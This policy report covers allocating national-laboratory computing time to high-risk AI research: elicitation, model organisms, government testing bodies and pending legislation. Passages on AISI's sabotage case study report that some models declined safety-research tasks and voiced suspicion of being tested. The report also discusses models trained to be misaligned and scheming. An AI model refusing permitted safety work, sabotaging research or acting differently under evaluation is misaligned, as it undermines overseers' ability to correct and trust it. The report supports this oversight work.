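# Allocating Computing Time in National Laboratories to High-Risk AI Research

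## What is high-risk AI research, and how much computing does it need?

High-risk AI research creates, draws out or measures dangerous abilities or harmful tendencies in AI models, and so could itself cause harm. For example, researchers may remove a model's protections to test whether it can help a beginner make a pathogen, or train a model to behave badly so they can study that behavior. This work needs computers, sometimes very large ones, and governments fund many of them. Someone therefore has to decide which researchers get computing time, for what experiments and under what rules. No country yet has a complete system for making these decisions.

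### The basic terms

"Compute" means the processing capacity used to train, run or study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and identifies training as the stage that uses the most compute.

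Computing centres commonly award time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so a job that keeps ten GPUs busy for ten hours uses 100 GPU-hours. An allocation gives a named project a fixed amount of this time over a fixed period, such as 50,000 GPU-hours over a year.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Sastry and colleagues note that owners can keep people away from chips, which are physical objects, but that a trained model is easy to share and hard to restrict. A laboratory can quickly close a user's account, but it cannot retrieve a copied model. Some developers publish the weights of their models, known as open-weight models. Others keep the weights and sell access over the internet.

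Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine training the model to refuse, filters on what the user sends and what the model returns, and further monitors. According to the same report, attackers still get past these safeguards at a high rate, which is a good reason to find out what a model can do without them.

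A national laboratory is a laboratory or computing centre that gets most of its funding from the state and is at least partly open to the country's researchers. The US Department of Energy funds 17 of them. Government institutes that test AI models on these facilities' computers also count as national laboratories here.

### The main kinds of research, their dangers and their cost

The most direct kind of high-risk AI research is a capability test with the safeguards off. Testers call getting the most out of a model "elicitation". In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the company's o3 model, which lacked the usual refusals. They used it to approximate what an attacker could get out of the ordinary version by trickery. Such a test only requires running the model,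 so a set of a few hundred questions probably takes a handful of GPU-hours. It takes more when testers allow repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their own open-weight model would need 367 tries at each challenge to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles.

The findings of such tests are themselves hazardous, because a record of which steps toward a weapon a model gets right, and which prompts produce those answers, would save an attacker the same work. In hacking tests, the model also issues commands, which can reach real computers if the test environment is not fully isolated. An incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, illustrated this danger.

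Some researchers go further and train a model to be as dangerous as they can make it. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of material. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it for harm, so Wallace and colleagues did this to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, before the company released it in 2025. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while its scores on general tests stayed about the same. For biology, they trained it to search the web and work through specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted. For hacking, they used 264 practice challenges.

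The tuned model improved substantially in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing requests, and hardly at all in hacking. On average it still scored below o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The group's conclusion applies only to this model as of summer 2025.

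OpenAI did not release the tuned weights, because anyone who stole them would have a more skilled model that no longer refused requests. The work also requires compute on a different scale. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with a budget of "7 figures USD in GPU hours". At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours. This is the hypothetical attacker's budget, not what OpenAI spent, but a laboratory that wanted to run this kind of study at full strength should plan for a similar amount.

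Model organisms need much less computing. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three, each fine-tuned in one narrow field (medicine, finance or sports). On questions outside those fields, the models gave misaligned answers, meaning answers that go against what a developer would intend, between 26.8 and 34.5 percent of the time. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment", and they need faulty models to find out how it happens.

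Researchers can train a misaligned model with very little data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) produced sycophantic models, which flatter and agree with the user, from about 20 training examples. The experiments reported in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) took roughly 1,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one GPU for six weeks. The same paper estimates that 100 fine-tuning runs on a model with 7 billion parameters take 80 GPU-hours, or 48 GPU-minutes a run. Larger models need more computing time. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* trained each model of 7 to 20 billion parameters five times, from different random starting points, but had enough compute to train each 70-billion-parameter model only once, so its results for the largest models rest on a single run of each.

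A small model organism would probably harm nobody if it leaked, because it is weak and a competent student could remake it in an afternoon. The same trait would be more dangerous in a model that can write and run code for hours without supervision, and those are the models people most want answers about.

Research on automating AI development measures how far a model can take over building better models. A typical experiment would give an AI agent a small model and some GPU time, ask it to find a better training method, and compare the result with what human researchers achieve. OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a risk category alongside biology and cybersecurity, but Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of their study because they judged that it was not close to the danger level at the time.

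This research is hazardous when it succeeds, because an agent that finds a better method makes AI more capable, whatever the experimenters intended. A stronger model can then do the next round of research faster. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes this feedback loop in an economic model of how an AI company divides its computing power. The model's main scenario assumes that research runs ten times as fast at the end of the process as at the start on the same amount of compute, but nobody has measured this. If the figure is roughly right, a short written description of the successful method could be worth as much to a thief as a set of model weights.

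There is also no natural limit on how much compute this research can use. A toy experiment fits on a few GPUs, but testing whether a method still works for the most advanced models requires training a large model with it. Training on that scale often takes thousands of specialised chips, as Sastry and colleagues note. Five thousand chips running for 90 days use 10.8 million GPU-hours, about ten thousand times the total for *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*.

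### When compute is not what is missing

Some of the most informative high-risk research uses hardly any compute. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people from the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (the filters that catch dangerous exchanges) switched off.

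The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The work took place in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial used low-risk materials, including a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right reagents from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

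The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at two of the three tasks. According to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and 18 percent succeeded at virus production, compared with 12 percent. The AI group did slightly worse at DNA assembly, with 16 percent succeeding compared with 18 percent.

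The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A moderate effect therefore remains plausible, though a very large one looks unlikely.

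The result is also dated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them used a combination of fragments and method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Bad advice, as well as poor lab technique, therefore seems to have held people back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find that AI helps more. Work done entirely on a computer already points that way. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

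A bigger machine would not have sped up any of this, because the scarce resources were people and time. The heaviest user in the trial got through 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. If all 77 participants had matched that, the total would have been 108 million tokens, or 300 GPU-hours at an assumed 100 tokens per second per GPU. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, one of the trial's co-authors says it took $1.9 million and the dedicated work of four people for over a year. The co-author names talent as the main barrier to more such trials, especially people who can run the operations, and expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to set up.

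Wallace and colleagues found a similar limit. They had many copies of their model vote on each biology answer, which used more compute but brought no improvement. The first reason they give for why they might have underestimated the model is a shortage of training data, which takes domain experts to collect.

Researchers disagree about how much academics in general lack compute. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) cites one study in which most academic researchers did not feel that compute was their main constraint, and others that found the gap with industry was limiting academic work at the frontier. These findings are compatible if most academics do not work at the frontier. The second finding matters more for high-risk research, because a fault in a 7-billion-parameter model may be weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

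The amount of compute a project uses is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Sastry and colleagues warn of narrow, specialised models that could have dangerous capabilities yet need little compute to train. A laboratory that closely reviewed only its largest allocations would miss these models.

### High-risk research and safety research

Safety research aims to make AI less likely to cause harm. Research is high-risk if the work itself could cause harm, whatever its aim, and a great deal of research is both. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends that safety researchers work on better methods for eliciting harmful capabilities, since nobody can guard against an ability that no test has revealed. Fine-tuning gpt-oss produced a more dangerous model than the one OpenAI published, but it also helped the company decide whether to publish.

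Much safety research carries almost no risk. For example, measuring how often a filter wrongly refuses ordinary science questions is useful and endangers nobody. A team that automates AI development to release its next product sooner, however, is doing high-risk work with no safety purpose. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model trained for harmless purposes, such as general science or defensive security, may also pick up harmful skills, so a project may be high-risk without its staff having noticed.

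Even sincere safety work can make models more capable, which will complicate enforcing any quota of computing time. Gan includes this possibility in simulations of a company that must fix the share it devotes to safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Committing early costs little in most of the cases tested, except when safety research also advances capability. The same rule then costs more or less than the regulator budgeted for.

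## What high-risk AI work do governments do now, and what would pending bills add?

Nearly all the high-risk AI research that governments do now is testing commercial models. The United States and the United Kingdom each have an institute to do this, and the US nuclear weapons agency has run its own classified tests. Companies take part voluntarily. Two bills in Congress would require the largest developers to participate, but neither has cleared a committee.

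### The US testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024 and later renegotiated, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026.

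Under the agreements NIST described in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may test a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so the government already routinely does the kind of elicitation that OpenAI did on its own models. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across government that CAISI convenes.

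NIST does not say where the models run. If a developer keeps the weights on its own machines and gives CAISI remote access, CAISI needs little computing and has no weights to protect. To run its own copy, CAISI would need GPUs and a very secure place to store the weights.

Its budget would buy little computing time in the second case. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story that Independent en Español ran as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* in November 2026. At the illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole sum would buy 5 million GPU-hours, less than half of what 5,000 chips use in 90 days, and the budget also has to pay the staff. The same story reports that the government dismissed a new director within days of hiring one in April, that the replacement resigned after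 a few months, and that the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office.

CAISI had also stopped publishing its research by November, according to the AP. In a letter of June 30, 2026, Senator Budd had asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing test results (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The centre still issues guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* covers ten voluntary practices, which the centre wrote with two security agencies, for handling incidents during training and testing. The guidance uses the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI is still more familiar. The new name follows an executive order requiring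 agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".

One recent example of such work is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with CAISI and released in October 2026. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help make something useful or harmful. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as possibly dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A set this size costs very little to run. The expensive part is paying experts to write and check the questions, and keeping the questions from developers,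 whose models would otherwise learn the answers.

### What the Department of Energy's laboratories do

Nuclear weapons risks are harder for CAISI or a private company to test for, because the people who can recognise a dangerous answer hold security clearances and mostly work for the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes the work as "red-teaming", in which experts try to break a system, in this case by looking for ways to misuse the model. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had put a frontier model in such an environment.

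After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic together built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. Each side held information that it could not show the other: NNSA had secrets about weapons, and Anthropic had its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with the company, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. They revised the classifier and repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial prompts.

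The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct overall. Those figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful, which in a set of 300 leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 percent of harmless conversations could still label all 80 correctly. This matters because most people who ask a chatbot about nuclear subjects are presumably asking about power stations, medicine or the news.

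The classifier produced some false alarms once Anthropic used it on real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged innocent conversations about current events. Another system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, then classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic said it would share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

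This is probably the best public example of national laboratories contributing to high-risk AI work. The laboratories contributed cleared experts, and the work involved only a few hundred prompts, which need almost no computing time.

The partnership also depended on good relations with one company. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over safeguards (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) raised the possibility that the order would affect the nuclear work. CAISI's agreement with Anthropic appears to have survived, since PYMNTS still counted the company among the centre's partners in May.

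In Section 3117 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Congress limited NNSA's spending on AI research and AI computing hardware to its nuclear security missions, for that year and later ones. The U.S. Code carries the provision as *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*. Outside bodies may use NNSA resources for a lasting national security AI programme if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with the nuclear work, according to a summary of the section in AGORA, a database of AI laws. NNSA therefore could not simply give GPU-hours at its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, to academics who study AI hacking. The provision leaves the rest of DOE free to set up a national security AI programme, so a civilian laboratory such as Argonne or Oak Ridge could host one more easily.

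DOE also runs AI "testbeds", computers set aside for experiments with new hardware and software. Seven laboratories have dedicated ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, a Department of Energy page. They range from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes (the linked computers that make up a large machine). DOE has systems for open science, sensitive unclassified information and classified data. Its staff use testbeds to red-team AI models, and the department works with other agencies on testing for risks that include weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks. Outside researchers can use some testbeds through the host laboratory, and others only through joint projects. The page names the old AI Safety Institute as a partner, so it was probably out of date before CAISI signed its new agreements.

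Two newer testbeds at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory serve the energy industry. The laboratory and DOE's energy cybersecurity office launched the first, Mjölnir, in April 2026. A user uploads an AI model that helps run or plan a power grid, and the platform attacks it. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how it performs when something fails, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Users can compare several models on the same attacks. Mjölnir is open to electric utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, national laboratories, research institutions and "other qualified organizations".

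Mjölnir measures what an attacker can do to a model. The second testbed, Stormbreaker, is closer to high-risk AI research, which more often studies how attackers could use models. It tests language models, and agents built on them, in simulated or real industrial control settings. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. Users can change one or more components, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect, or they can make a task steadily harder until the model fails. Operators can use Stormbreaker to learn how well AI would help defend or attack a power system. Anyone interested has to inquire by email. The department has not published how much computing time users can expect on either testbed.

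### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), like CAISI, is part of a government department, but it has far more resources. It lists a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Its remit is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before and after release, studies how to make them safer, and publishes many of its testing tools. Its research covers cyber attacks, ways to get around safeguards, and whether models can copy themselves or escape human control.

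In April 2026 AISI published a detailed example of this work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an AI research assistant inside a leading company would sabotage safety research. Companies increasingly use models to help train and monitor other models, so a model with aims of its own could quietly do that work badly.

The team tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They built on Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model writes the user's messages and simulates the results of any commands the tested model runs, so attempted sabotage would damage nothing real. The second model can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach.

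Petri's scenes often looked fake, so the team studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, communicates with the company's servers and imitated those exchanges. They then varied four things across scenarios: the aim of the research, the task, whether the research was about the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. A typical scenario might ask the model to prepare training data that would make a model less likely to protect itself from shutdown.

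Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. A grading model flagged some conversations, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged every one a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined safety research tasks as inappropriate, particularly when the research would reduce models' autonomy. A laboratory that used such models as assistants on high-risk projects could run into the same refusals.

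A model may behave well because it suspects a test, which makes this result hard to interpret. The early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that possibility in 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5. These figures count only the suspicions the models stated. The team also asked models to compare pairs of transcripts and pick the one that came from a test. On ordinary programming tasks, the tests imitated real use well, and the best model picked correctly only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, models still judged the tests to be more test-like than real use.

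Souly and colleagues call their findings initial evidence, which seems fair. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught. They also had trouble tuning the grading model that searched for sabotage, because they had no confirmed case to work from. Testing a model deliberately trained to sabotage research, known as a model organism, would show whether the test can detect sabotage. All four models date from 2025, so the results do not apply to the stronger models released since.

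### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

Since June 2026 the US government has had a second route for testing models, and the intelligence agencies run much of it. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In May the Washington Post had reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026).

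The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. The process must set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models exceed it, after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing would count, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

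Under the order, the 30 days come before the company gives the model to its other trusted partners. Press reports usually describe them as coming before the model's wider release, but the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation. The Brennan Center adds that a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections, though it might expect legal and financial trouble.

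A company has less choice about the label, because the NSA can assess any model without telling the developer (Breaking Defense, 2026). Breaking Defense quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objected that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, check the government's assessments. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers. The proposal would bring in outside experts, but only from a short list of government contractors.

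The administration finalised the framework on August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It had not published the text by September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The order and officials' remarks are therefore the main public sources on the framework's contents.

Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told major developers on August 4 that the programme would leave out open-weight models. The exclusion has some logic, because a month of early access helps most when the developer can still restrict the model afterwards. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so a test before release is the last chance to act on a bad result.

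It is unclear how much testing has taken place under the framework. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

The framework is also narrower than CAISI's work. The order's benchmark covers only hacking, not biological weapons, nuclear weapons or sabotage by the model. The order provides no new money for testing, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

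### The bills in Congress

The broader of the two bills is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within DOE within 90 days of enactment.

The programme would apply to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). If one GPU does 400 trillion useful operations per second, training at that scale takes about 70 million GPU-hours. All the academic experiments described so far fall far below this. The threshold would cover the leading companies but not the small, specialised models that Sastry and colleagues warn about. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved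 it by joint resolution.

Developers of these systems would have to take part and, on request, give DOE whatever it needed for its tests, which could include code, training data and weights. Nobody could lawfully release a covered system without complying, and the bill counts publishing an open-source model as a release. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A developer could use a model internally without "deploying" it as the bill defines the term, but would still have to take part.

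DOE would test for "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, use by foreign adversaries as a weapon, threats to infrastructure, and "scheming" (deceiving the people in charge). It would use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, give each developer a report, and recommend ways to contain dangerous systems. It would also draw up options for regulation, up to and including nationalisation, for use if artificial superintelligence seemed likely. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and would update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

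S. 2938 would be a large change from today's voluntary testing and a large job for DOE, but it does not authorise money for the work or mention the national laboratories or their computers. If DOE collected model weights from every leading developer, it would need somewhere to run the models and would become one of the world's most attractive targets for theft.

The House bill covers only nuclear risks. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965), on July 27, 2026. It would direct NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. The bill would in effect give a legal basis to the kind of testing NNSA did with Anthropic and extend it to other large developers.

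Under the ATOMIC Act, the national laboratories would test whether AI models reveal sensitive nuclear information, bypass their own safeguards, deceive people, or act unpredictably in high-stakes situations, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The laboratories would also help develop containment methods and technical standards. DOE would report to Congress within a year and then annually during the seven-year programme. Developers would provide secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. The sponsors' announcement does not mention any fines.

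The bill's scope is slightly uncertain. Its sponsors say that it covers only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News (2026) adds an alternative test based on training compute and gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. That unit measures speed, but the bill almost certainly means total operations, as S. 2938 does. According to Deseret News, an "AI nuclear incident" would include a model generating help with building a weapon, loss of control of nuclear material, and scheming that involves weapons or facilities.

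A member of Maloy's staff told Deseret News that testing the largest developers would in effect test smaller companies too, because many smaller models learn from the outputs of bigger ones. This is doubtful as a general rule, because testing an original open-weight model would not show how someone else's later fine-tuning changes it.

Neither bill has moved far. S. 2938 was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. H.R. 9965 went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). As of early August, AIP's tracking page, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action on H.R. 9965 after its introduction. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass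 before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their contents could return in other legislation. A draft AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office, for example, has sections with the same titles as the main parts of S. 2938.

### Who gets computing time

Nearly all of this work is government testing. CAISI and NNSA test companies' models with government specialists, and the NSA is to do the same under the executive order. None of these arrangements awards computing time to outside researchers. The two bills would expand government testing. S. 2938 also calls for classified assessments by independent third parties "to the extent feasible", which would allow some outsiders to take part. They would presumably need clearances, and they would assess models for DOE's programme rather than pursue their own questions.

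DOE's testbeds give outsiders access to machines. The testbeds open to general research are mostly for work on hardware and software, while Mjölnir and Stormbreaker are for energy systems. A university group could probably study attacks on power grids at Livermore if the laboratory agreed, but DOE describes no open route for work on pathogens or on models that deceive their developers.

AISI has the most promising combination because it already pays outside teams and has priority on public machines. However, its grants do not automatically give those teams a share of its priority.

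A university group that wanted to repeat OpenAI's worst-case training on a newer open-weight model could need 500,000 GPU-hours. In the United States, the August framework excludes open-weight models, NNSA would have to charge the full cost, and CAISI has no computing time to award. The group would therefore have to apply to an ordinary public computing programme and compete with climate scientists and physicists.

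## What are the arguments for and against using public laboratories?

Supporters argue that public laboratories can give high-risk AI research access to classified information, freedom from commercial pressure, secure computers, and a place where rival companies might all bring their models. Critics reply that companies have the best models and staff, that public money can fund reckless work, and that a government laboratory may end up building the weapons it studies. The strength of each argument depends on the laboratory and the project.

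### The case for a public site

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for AISI, argues that only governments can run tests related to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. This is clearly true of nuclear weapons, as NNSA's work with Anthropic showed, but less true elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, which proposes a new federally funded laboratory for the Commerce Department, accepts that researchers can do much of the work on AI security without classified information. Most model organism research requires no secret information.

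A public laboratory also has no product to sell. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, also argues for federally funded assessors because they would be independent of developers. But governments have interests too. The proposed Commerce laboratory would both assess the security of AI models and help promote American AI exports, which would make it awkward for its staff to report that a leading American export was dangerous.

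Universities lack the machines for the largest experiments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost of training one frontier model at $10 million to $100 million and concluded that no academic group could raise enough money to train future models. Testing takes much less computing power, and *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists' proposal to expand CAISI, suggests that a cluster of 128 to 512 GPUs would be enough. Even 128 GPUs running continuously supply 1.1 million GPU-hours a year, more than twice what a university group might need to repeat OpenAI's worst-case training.

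Security is harder to provide, because some tests require the model's weights, which the laboratory would then have to guard. The same proposal cites researchers who think that neither existing data centres nor AI companies could keep out a determined foreign state. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the standard for stopping organised criminals. University computing centres are presumably less secure still, because they are designed to give many people access. Since ordinary public machines are not secure enough either, this is an argument for building a new facility. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the expanded centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, compared with CAISI's current $10 million a year.

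A neutral site could also test rival companies' models under the same conditions. Competition law and trade secrets limit what companies can tell each other, and the UK government suggested that its institute could act as a trusted intermediary. Five developers already let CAISI test their models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Livermore's Mjölnir testbed already serves as a neutral test site for the energy industry, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. But an unreleased frontier model is much more valuable to a competitor than a model that helps balance a power grid.

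### How neutral is the government?

The US government's dispute with Anthropic gives companies a reason to hesitate. When President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology, Idaho National Laboratory was piloting Claude for programming and other tasks, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the NSA lost access to one of Anthropic's models in June because of the dispute. The NSA also decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

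The courts have not settled the matter. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in its challenge to the broader restrictions. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2-1 to let the Pentagon keep labelling the company a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work. The Pentagon has since stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

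This dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about safety testing, and CAISI's agreement with Anthropic apparently remained in place. Still, Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the government's actions discourage companies from speaking frankly with it about how to use their technology. A company would probably want a guarantee that a contract dispute could not affect its weights or its place in a testing programme. A legal guarantee would protect the company better than a laboratory's promise, because a president can overrule the laboratory.

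### Would the models and the people come?

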